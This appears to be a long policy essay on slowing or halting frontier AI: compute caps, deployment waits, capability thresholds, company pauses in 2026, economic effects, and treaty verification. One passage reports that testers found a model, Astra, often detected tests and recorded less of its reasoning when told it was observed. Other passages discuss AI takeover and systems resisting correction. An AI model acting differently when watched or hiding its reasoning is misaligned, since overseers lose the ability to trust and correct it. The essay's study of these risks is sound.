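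The AI Futures Project had considered stricter figures in August. Companies would spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and at least 25 per cent on published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities. The publication requirement is meant to remove the incentive to disguise capabilities research as safety work, since a company would pay for the compute and then share the findings with its competitors. The project assumed that safety research would still advance capabilities about as much as another 5 per cent of compute.

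A cap slows research immediately, including the work that people do without much help from AI, while a waiting period does little at first and more later. Most of the delay from a cap comes while AI systems are still fairly weak. The project would rather have that time later, when models are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) recommends, because of this difference, that governments combine the two if politics allows. It rates caps as similar to or slightly better than waiting periods, which it calls lags, and freezes, which forbid using any model above a fixed level of ability for AI research. The ratings are close enough that a measure should take priority if it is much easier to get adopted. The estimated delays of one year for a cap and two months for a wait don't show that caps are far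 better, because they compare a severe cap of 15 per cent with a mild wait of 60 days. In August the project's suggested wait was nine months.

Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over. They want governments to use the year to set up a more durable arrangement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes one, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. This scenario is a recommendation, so its date is even weaker evidence of what such measures could achieve than the simulated delays are.

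### Thresholds

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. The government would block companies from training or deploying models above set capability levels unless their safety and security had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the levels, which his proposal doesn't specify, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. NDTV Profit reports that in September he had suggested a similar system of checkpoints, and thought that limits on compute or on the use of AI to improve AI might be easier to circumvent than tests of how models behave. His waiting period is a limit on the use of AI to improve AI, so he evidently considers the risk of circumvention tolerable.

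Nobody can calculate in advance how much delay a threshold would cause. A company that can demonstrate the required safety on the day its model reaches the threshold loses no time. One that needs another nine months loses up to nine months on models above that level, though it can use the time to prepare better data and algorithms for the next run. The delay could therefore range from nothing to a permanent halt, depending on how hard the safety problem is and how strict the agency is. This variability is also the main attraction of a threshold, because the delay starts when models become dangerous and lasts until the safety problem is solved.

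The difficulty is that somebody has to judge whether a model is safe enough. In August, the AI Futures Project worked through a version that limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations lead to catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a set limit. The project supposed that a full-speed race would carry a 75 per cent chance of AI taking over permanently, and guessed that this regime could cut that to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Assuming three frontier companies, it arrived at a limit of roughly 1 per cent per company per month.

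A slowdown could make the world less safe if the monthly limit on risk stayed the same. If three companies each used their full allowance, the total risk would reach 40 per cent after about 17 months. If slower progress stretched the dangerous period to three years, the total would reach about 66 per cent. To prevent this, the assessors would have to tighten the limit as the period grew longer.

In August the project said that risk limits were its best guess at the ideal form of regulation, provided that competent assessors existed and could resist pressure from the companies. By December Lifland was referring readers to a newer post from the group, which argued that risk limits were not the right way to slow AI down at present. He thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because people know so little about measuring these risks. He still wants the government to have the power to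 block models, because he trusts the companies' judgement even less.

Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh its drawbacks, but they propose a plan for one. The government would specify the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI faster. The plan is meant to have these measures ready in advance, so it would buy no time today.

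Thresholds also need a measure of ability. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and has published its base models' scores over time. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute. But base models have not yet had the further training that teaches them to reason and act, and much of the recent progress came from that training. A regulator who watched only perplexity might miss the gains that matter for automated research.

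### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in August because its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) credits the company with an expensive decision, but notes that OpenAI released Astra even though testers had said they could not determine whether the model was safe. The testers had found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

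In September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again, and said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. By early December it had released a newer frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The two pauses may have improved OpenAI's security, but they evidently did not delay a better model for long.

Anthropic's delay was more deliberate. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes him as saying that no safety incident prompted the decision. He will extend the delay if he is dissatisfied with progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000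 security issues in its internal systems.

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the six weeks, though he thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving algorithms and data, and the model they start training in January will benefit from whatever they find.

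*A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. This could be consistent with Lifland's estimate, though the two sound very different. Anthropic's next model may well arrive several weeks late, while the more distant date at which AI becomes dangerous hardly changes, because later models can catch up.

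The simulation also leaves out how the staff used the time. Dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are to follow. If they stay in those areas, Anthropic will have fewer people working on capabilities long after January, which could delay its progress more than postponing the training run does. More people would also be working on safety each month, so a few days of delay could be more useful than they seem.

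Anthropic also adopted its 14-day waiting period for each new model that advances the frontier. Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. They came 11 days after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, so the company now has many more investors who may object to a longer delay. But a small voluntary delay is also an easy way to look responsible. Lifland still calls the effect of the 14-day wait non-negligible if the company keeps it up throughout a period of rapid progress, and he values the practice it provides.

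### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei does not think voluntary steps are enough, and in the same essay he outlined a federal law for frontier companies. It has five elements: risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, evaluators placed inside the companies, a speed limit that rules out full recursive self-improvement, and control over how fast the frontier advances. By full recursive self-improvement he means AI models that build their successors, which build theirs, without any human intervention or understanding.

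The first three elements would not necessarily buy any time. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and every frontier company would have to admit the outside evaluators Amodei had proposed in September. A company could do all this while training at full speed. The measures would cause a delay only if somebody found a problem and the government blocked a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk, a power Amodei wants it to have.

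thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports these requirements but doubts that they would constrain a company determined to satisfy them only on paper. He can't see how to specify a risk report that such a company would find difficult to game. If he is right, the delay from the proposal would come almost entirely from its last two elements, the waiting period and the thresholds. The waiting period comes with a suggested number of days. The thresholds could buy far more time, but without values they remain a promise to choose some later.

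Amodei also wants the federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas, which could lengthen a delay. If a state where frontier companies do their research required a nine-month wait, companies would have to follow the longer rule there.

In a statement from OpenAI a few hours later, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, UA.News reports. Unlike all of Amodei's proposals, this would restrict how capable AI may become without restricting how fast it gets there.

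A ceiling of this kind delays nothing until AI reaches it. Suppose governments set the limit at systems twice as capable as the best human experts, on some agreed scale, and the frontier would reach that level in three years. Companies could race for those three years, automating AI research and replacing most office workers, without breaking the rule. They would then have to stop developing anything more capable. If the limit were flexible, governments could raise it as safety research advanced, and the ceiling would work like a series of thresholds above human ability.

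A ceiling at twice the capability of the best experts might come too late to prevent a loss of control, because a system that capable might already be able to resist correction. It would also come too late for workers, almost by definition, since an employer needs only a machine that does the job as well as a person at a lower price.

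## What would continue during a halt

Every model companies had already built would still exist during a halt. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that if companies stopped building more powerful AI tomorrow, people could use ChatGPT as they do today, and businesses could keep finding new uses for it. Customers might even get better models for a while, because companies could release models they had already trained.

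AI can do much more than people use it for. In Mint, the economist Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, points out that OpenAI claims to have settled 377 open questions in mathematics in 722 manuscripts, while the bank he uses still has no chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer. To build one, a bank has to give a model access to its payment records, decide which transfers the model may reverse, and train staff to handle the rest. Banks could continue all of this work during a halt.

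Businesses might even adopt existing AI faster during a halt. Rajan argues that heavy spending on training already pressures AI companies to find revenue, and that this is why Anthropic launched Ode, a joint venture that places its engineers inside non-technology firms. A company that could no longer train models would have more staff available for this work and no newer models to sell.

An unchanged model can also take over more work as it gets cheaper to run. Suppose a model needs $30 of computing to handle an insurance claim that a clerk handles for $20. No insurer would use it. If the cost of running it halves in a year, the same model can then do the work for $15, and the clerk may lose her job.

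A halt to training and research would free chips for customers and probably lower prices, as a cap on research compute would. Rajan expects a slowdown in building data centres to raise prices instead, which would give employers less reason to replace people with AI. He wants to gain time to introduce AI more deliberately, without stopping its development or use. Over the next few years, a limit on data centres might therefore protect more jobs than a halt to research.

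### How far firms have got

In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 18 per cent of firms reported using AI in November 2025 and about 22 per cent in July 2026. At that pace, 6 points a year, it would take almost ten years to reach 80 per cent. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rise over those eight months could be anywhere between 3 and 5 points, so reaching 80 per cent could take between about eight and thirteen years.

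This straight line may understate the pace of adoption. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and fastest around the halfway point. A standard S-curve through the same two figures reaches 80 per cent in about seven years. A halt might also bring some adoption forward, because firms waiting for the next model before they reorganise would lose that reason to wait.

Anthropic (2026) found signs of unusually fast diffusion within the United States. Differences between states in the use of its Claude models shrank between August and November 2025 and would disappear in two to five years at the same rate. Important technologies of the twentieth century took about half a century to spread fully across the country. Anthropic warns that its data cover only three months and can't rule out much slower diffusion. Use could also become equal across states while firms in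 all of them still used AI for very little.

But the straight-line projection may also overstate how fast adoption would spread. The most eager firms adopt first, and a roofing company may never find much use for a language model. Models also improved between the two surveys, which probably persuaded some firms to start using AI, and a halt would stop those improvements. The Census figure also measures how many firms use AI, not how much they use it, so a café that writes its menu with ChatGPT counts the same as an insurer that automates its claims department.

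Large companies are using AI more, but it has had little effect on their profits so far. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent were expanding AI agents beyond trials, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same share as in 2025.

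One reason may be that most firms have added AI to their old procedures. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents who reported the largest gains said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. This doesn't prove that redesign causes the gains, since successful firms can better afford it, and McKinsey sells advice on such projects. About a fifth of respondents said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, so lower prices alone would probably increase it.

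Employers tend to overestimate how soon AI will let them reduce staff. In 2025, 32 per cent of employers surveyed expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 per cent said it had. Even so, 39 per cent now expect reductions over the next year, and a halt would give them little reason to cancel plans based on models they already use.

### More code but little more software

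In software, a large gain in one task can become a small gain in the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared programmers who started using AI tools with similarly active ones in the same week a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for a programmer who has adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

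| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage that gives equal weight to code *K* and human review *H*, this corresponds to

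output = [(*K*^−3 + *H*^−3)/2]^(−1/3).

If *K* and *H* both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 per cent, which is practically the most that code alone can add. But if the firm also doubles its review capacity, output rises to 2.5 times its original level. A firm could do that during a halt by hiring reviewers or moving programmers into review.

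Some of the gap might never close without better models. If reviewers are slow because current models make hard-to-find mistakes, only a model that makes fewer mistakes will help much. Demirer and colleagues expect future progress to depend on both better models and wider use of AI across the stages of production.

The study also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which could be a serious omission. In the McKinsey survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI.

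### What existing models could still add

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) estimates how much AI would raise productivity if models stopped improving. The company had Claude read 100,000 conversations and judge how long each task would have taken a professional alone and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI reduced the time by about 80 per cent. Anthropic weighted the savings by each task's share of US wages and assumed no gain for tasks missing from its sample. If the whole economy adopted the models over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year, or about 20 per cent in total, which would roughly double its recent growth rate.

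The result depends heavily on how firms respond. Suppose that a ninth of all work now takes a fifth of the time it used to. If firms keep doing the same mix of tasks, they save about 9 per cent of their hours and productivity rises by about 10 per cent. Anthropic's formula would give 20 per cent, because it assumes that firms do much more of the work that has become faster. A school can't do that if lesson plans take less time but teachers still have to spend the same hours in the classroom.

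The estimated time savings may also be too large, because Claude has no data on how long people spend checking or correcting its work after a conversation ends. Anthropic notes that most controlled trials found smaller savings, including 40, 26 and 14 per cent, and that some found losses. With a typical saving of 40 per cent, the same formula would give about 0.6 points a year.

In January 2026 Anthropic recalculated its estimate under other assumptions.

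| Assumption | Extra productivity growth a year |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 1.8 points |
| Some of Claude's attempts fail | 1.0 to 1.2 points |
| Slow tasks hold back the faster ones | 0.7 to 0.9 points |
| Both of these | 0.6 to 0.8 points |
| Workers can easily shift towards the faster tasks | 2.2 to 2.6 points |

The lower estimates seem more realistic for those models. For tasks that hold one another back, Anthropic used an elasticity of 0.5, which is higher than the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found in software, although the two figures measure slightly different things. Economy-wide adoption within ten years would also be faster than the Census trend. But the estimates are for models released before Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and a halt that began now would leave firms with much more capable ones. The estimates also omit any gains from faster scientific research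 or from reorganising whole companies.

### Which jobs a halt would protect

A halt would protect jobs that only better models could take. Counting the tasks for which people use AI does not reliably identify those jobs. Anthropic found that in 49 per cent of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, but some of those tasks take up little of the working day. Anthropic therefore also estimated the share of a worker's time that goes to tasks Claude can do successfully. Data entry workers rank near the top, even though Claude covers only two of their nine tasks, because one of the two takes up most of their time. Microbiologists rank lower than their task count suggests, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes up most of their time.

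Longer tasks are harder for AI. When businesses connected Claude to their own software, it succeeded at about 60 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45 per cent of those that would take five hours or more. These rates may overstate the model's ability, because customers choose tasks they expect it to complete.

Suppose ten analysts each write one report a day, which takes five hours. A model attempts every report first, and an analyst needs an hour to check each attempt and five hours to redo a failure. The existing model succeeds on 45 per cent of reports, so a report takes an average of 3.75 hours of human work, and seven or eight analysts can do the work of ten. A better model that succeeds on 95 per cent would reduce the average to 1.25 hours, and two or three analysts would be enough. If the firm wants no more reports than before, the existing model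 would eliminate two or three jobs even during a halt, but the halt would prevent the loss of about five others.

In general, a halt would give the most protection to people whose work involves long projects, mistakes that are hard to spot, or supervising others. It would also protect manual workers from robots that need more capable AI. It would protect data entry workers and customer service staff much less. The young workers in exposed occupations whose employment has already fallen would probably get little protection too, since junior staff tend to get shorter, more routine tasks.

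A halt might also improve pay in some of the jobs it protected. Anthropic cites an argument by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that automating part of a job can raise the worker's income, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. The gain lasts only until machines can do the whole job. If they are right, a halt could keep some workers at the point where AI helps them most, and this is a better employment argument for a halt than the number of jobs saved. It would not help workers whose remaining tasks are easy for others to learn, such as a travel agent left issuing tickets and collecting payments after the employer starts using AI to plan trips.

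### Fewer jobs saved, fewer benefits lost

Existing models would keep spreading during a halt, so governments would still need to provide income support and retraining. This weakens the job-loss case for a halt. Supporters can reply that the remaining displacement would be gradual and add little to unemployment, and that a halt would remove the danger of a much faster wave caused by better models. This reply is fair, but it also supports a slowdown, which could spread out the displacement from better models without giving them up.

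The same diffusion strengthens the case for a halt based on an intelligence explosion, because a halt would sacrifice less of AI's benefit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, makes this argument. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises his view that AI frozen at today's capabilities would still bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years. That roughly matches Anthropic's reduced estimate of 1 point a year, which would return US productivity growth to its rate in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and that people have to avoid the risks of AI if they want to benefit from the growth.

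He expects far more from a later pause. On a Lawfare podcast he predicted that even if AI stopped at roughly human level, there would be abundance for everyone and economies could double in size every year. That forecast is much more speculative and doesn't apply to a halt today. Most workers could also still lose their jobs. In the slowdown his group recommends, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the rest live on a dividend paid to every citizen.

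Opponents of a halt can answer that halting today would still give up most of what AI could bring. If better models raised economic growth to 10 per cent a year, output would be 2.6 times its present level after a decade. With ordinary growth of 3 per cent it would be 1.34 times, and an extra percentage point of growth from existing models would raise that to 1.48. Existing models would supply only about a ninth of the additional output. But in Jones's model, if extra income loses its value fairly quickly, growth of 10 per cent a year justifies an extinction risk of only about 5 per cent. Anyone who accepts that and thinks the risk is higher can still favour a halt, even if it means losing the other eight-ninths.

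Kokotajlo's argument works less well against Bostrom, whose case for hurrying rests on the lives that superintelligence might save by curing disease and stopping ageing. Today's models may help researchers find drugs, but nobody has shown that they could do anything comparable. Unless they can, their spread during a halt would make up for much more of the lost economic benefit than of the lost medical benefit.

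People who want a halt for both reasons therefore face a trade-off between saving jobs and keeping the benefits of AI. If existing models can already do most of what better ones would do, a halt gives up few benefits but saves few jobs. The less existing models can do, the more jobs a halt saves and the more benefits it gives up. A halt could keep most of the benefits and still protect most workers only if the valuable uses of AI differed from the ones that replace people. Existing models would have to be good enough for research and medicine, for example, but not for most office work. That is possible, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect it, since people already use the same models to write software, search documents and answer customers.

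## Whether a halt could be enforced

If a company stops improving its models while its rivals continue, it loses customers and may not make anyone safer. Governments that compete with one another face a similar problem. The strength of the temptation to continue, and what could remove it, depend on who has to stop.

### One company stops

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to stop or continue. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented and include the harm each company expects to suffer from accidents.

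| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 5, 5 | 1, 8 |
| A continues | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B stops, A gets 5 by stopping and 8 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 1 by stopping and 4 by continuing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true of B. So both continue and get 4 each, although they would get 5 each if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

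A government can change the result by fining companies that continue. With a fine of 4, continuing is worth 4 when the rival stops and nothing when the rival continues, so both companies do better by stopping. Any fine above 3 would have the same effect. Without a law, a company gains by stopping only if it expects its own work to hurt it badly, or if customers, staff and investors would reward it for stopping. Such rewards may explain why companies paused for a few weeks in 2026, but they are unlikely to sustain a pause of several years.

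### One country stops

No higher authority can fine a country. Suppose that each of two countries gains 10 if it alone continues AI research and loses 10 if it alone stops, because better AI brings military and economic power. Each country would lose 100 in an AI disaster, wherever it began. The chance of a disaster is 5 per cent if both countries continue, 4 per cent if only one does, and zero if neither does.

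| | China stops | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| US stops | 0, 0 | −14, 6 |
| US continues | 6, −14 | −5, −5 |

Here too, each country does better by continuing. If China continues, a US halt lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, a gain of 1, but the US loses 10 in power. In this model, stopping alone is better only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 10 percentage points. That could be true of a country so far ahead that nobody else could build a dangerous system for many years.

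The United States does not seem to have such a lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China stopped as well, the next developer might need a couple of years. These rough figures date from November 2025, and the lead may have changed since. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, six months of work would remove about 5 per cent of it, and only if the Chinese company used the results.

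Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks a US slowdown would also slow China. He told 80,000 Hours that Chinese developers copy American ideas and train on the output of American models, and that he assumes Chinese spies have penetrated the US companies. If half of China's progress depends on the US frontier advancing, a Chinese company would need a year to close a six-month gap. This is a good reason to think China would take longer to catch up during a halt than the size of the US lead suggests, but Chinese companies could respond by doing more research of their own.

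A slowdown would preserve the US lead over China for longer than a halt would. Kokotajlo guesses that progress would slow by 25 to 50 per cent if US companies had to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers. With US progress at half speed, a six-month lead would last a year if Chinese companies kept up their full pace, and two years if they slowed by a quarter.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what one country's halt can achieve. Nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it, so foreign developers could keep improving the best open model available when a US halt began.

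### All leading countries stop

Now suppose both governments think AI is much more dangerous. They put the chance of disaster at 25 per cent if both continue and 20 per cent if only one does. The other figures stay the same.

| | China stops | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| US stops | 0, 0 | −30, −10 |
| US continues | −10, −30 | −25, −25 |

Because racing alone is now worth −10, the United States does better by stopping if China stops, though it still does better by continuing if China continues. Each government therefore wants to stop as long as it trusts the other to do so. With these numbers, a government does better on average by stopping if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will stop.

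Governments that are less afraid of AI might still keep an agreement if inspectors were likely to catch cheating. Under the 4 and 5 per cent risks in the earlier table, a country that cheats alone gains 6. Suppose a country caught in time gains nothing and suffers a penalty of 10. Cheating is then not worthwhile if the chance of being caught is above 37.5 per cent. Inspectors don't have to be perfect to deter a government that expects only a modest gain, but they would have to be much better to deter one that expects to dominate the world.

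Real governments also differ in what they expect from a race. Kokotajlo suspects that Chinese leaders don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and believe their position will improve with time. He thinks they would become more interested in a deal if they concluded they couldn't catch up. The United States may be harder to persuade because it is ahead.

### What inspectors would check

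The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a detailed attempt to make a worldwide halt verifiable. It would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people could build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country.

The treaty would first limit the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would have to hand over the code and data for review, use only approved methods, and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs would be illegal. This limit is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many operations.

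Between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025, and the treaty would let people keep using them. It would cap their further training at 10^23 operations, because developers could otherwise improve them without starting new ones.

To enforce these limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025. At realistic speeds, 16 of these chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with a smaller cluster could break the rules only very slowly.

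Large data centres are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one independent check among several. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. For small clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews and police investigations.

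New chips would be easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a declared data centre. But China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too.

Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing, because a data centre would be allowed to run existing models for customers but not to train new ones. With current methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so requiring slow cables would prevent large training runs while still letting data centres serve customers. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it produced the declared result.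 If they could not be sure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Secure monitoring built into the chips would make verification less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop. Some designs for checking existing data centres are also at an early stage. Cankaya presents *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* as a working draft and asks experts to point out its errors. A halt that began in 2027 would probably need inspectors inside data centres, including some that governments consider sensitive.

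Finally, the treaty would restrict research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways of training across scattered sites. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and Scher and colleagues think that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. A large secret project would therefore be hard to staff without anyone noticing, but a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers could escape attention.

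### Catching a cheat

Governments would use their own intelligence services to look for violations, and the treaty would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. With credible evidence against a site, the coalition could order an inspection, and the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year unless the coalition's leaders agreed on another limit.

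The draft's inspection procedure has a serious weakness, because the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. An inspection would need the consent of every member of the executive council, and at first those two countries would be the only members. Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other side would have only that suspicion to act on.

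The treaty's penalties would begin with sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members would be permitted to sabotage AI projects, seize chips or destroy data centres by military force, even in countries that had not signed. A nuclear-armed rival might not believe a threat to bomb its data centres, and carrying out the threat could start a war. Enforcement would be much more credible against a small country or a company than against the United States or China, which the treaty most needs to restrain.

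### Why better algorithms erode a compute limit

A limit on compute works only while dangerous models need more compute than the limit allows. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose a dangerous model would need 10,000 H100s for a training run of a certain length. The table shows how many H100s would be needed to do the same job in the same time in later years, both at the estimated rate and at a much slower rate that a successful research ban might achieve.

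| Years from now | Chips needed if efficiency triples each year | Chips needed if efficiency rises 30 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 5,917 |
| 4 | 123 | 3,501 |
| 6 | 14 | 2,072 |
| 10 | Fewer than 1 | 725 |

A project that intelligence services could probably find today would fit below the 16-chip limit within six years at the historical rate, but would take more than 24 years at the slower rate. Governments that want to halt AI for decades therefore have to either restrict research as well as training, however unpopular that would be, or keep lowering the limit until inspectors have to monitor home computers.

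A sudden advance like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could also make the limits unsafe before governments had time to change them. The transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress.

In the draft, Scher and colleagues wrote that inspectors could concentrate on training because existing models did not seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. That assumption already looks dated, since METR has found that AI contributes substantially to research at Anthropic. Inspectors would now also have to stop people from using existing models to invent better algorithms, which is much harder to detect than a large training run. This problem probably gets worse each year without an agreement.

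### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, proposes similar inspections for a different purpose. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project wants a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, with companies in several countries moving gradually towards superintelligence. In the project's scenario, this delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

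Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the inspections in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Both countries would tell chip makers to sell only to licensed customers and would trace existing chips through sales records. They would then move the chips to data centres that both sides could monitor with equipment that might be ready in one or two years. The project estimates that the countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret effort using the rest would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

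Kokotajlo makes a good argument about secret projects that use the remaining hidden chips. If a project with very few chips could reach superintelligence in two years, companies with vastly more chips could do it in months, and the present situation would be even more dangerous than most people think. If a shortage of chips would instead make an intelligence explosion slow, secret projects are a smaller threat. Sceptics who doubt an intelligence explosion because AI systems would run short of chips should therefore accept that a halt would be easier to enforce.

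Plan A and the draft treaty differ most on research. The treaty would restrict it, while Plan A would require companies to publish almost everything except the models themselves. Rival companies could then spot dangerous work immediately, but a secret project could use the same publications. The treaty would leave such a project with less research to draw on, but it would also limit what scientists may study and publish.

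Plan A also lets companies accumulate far more compute. If the agreement collapsed, a race that would have taken a year before might take a month. Kokotajlo proposes letting each country destroy the other's new data centres. The chips could be designed to stop working unless the rival kept sending a code. Alternatively, the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory.

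This threat may not be credible either. A country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own, so it might tolerate some cheating to protect its economy. Kokotajlo accepts that it would tolerate minor violations, and thinks only an extreme threat would justify the loss. But governments may disagree about which threats are extreme. A critic of the AI Futures Project complains that the plan explains how each country could see and destroy the other's compute but offers almost no procedure for making decisions. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that Taiwan, the Netherlands, Canada and others would bargain for their own interests. Kokotajlo replies that another country could take Canada's place, but there is no easy substitute for Taiwan's chip factories.

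Whether Plan A is worth the risk of collapse depends on what would happen without it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if the agreement failed, it could produce an intelligence explosion that a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if the agreement lasts and 80 per cent if it collapses, with a one in four chance of collapse. The overall risk is then about 24 per cent, which is much better than no agreement for someone who expects a 75 per cent risk without one, but much worse for someone who expects 10 per cent.

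Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance that its plan, or something like it, will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo still sees a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

### Have people stopped a technology before?

Some technologies have been stopped, although opponents of a halt often say that this is impossible. But those technologies had features that made them easier to stop, which AI lacks.

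In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. A conference at Asilomar in February 1975 replaced the moratorium with safety guidelines, though it kept a ban on some of the most dangerous experiments. US authorities issued formal rules in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety grew.

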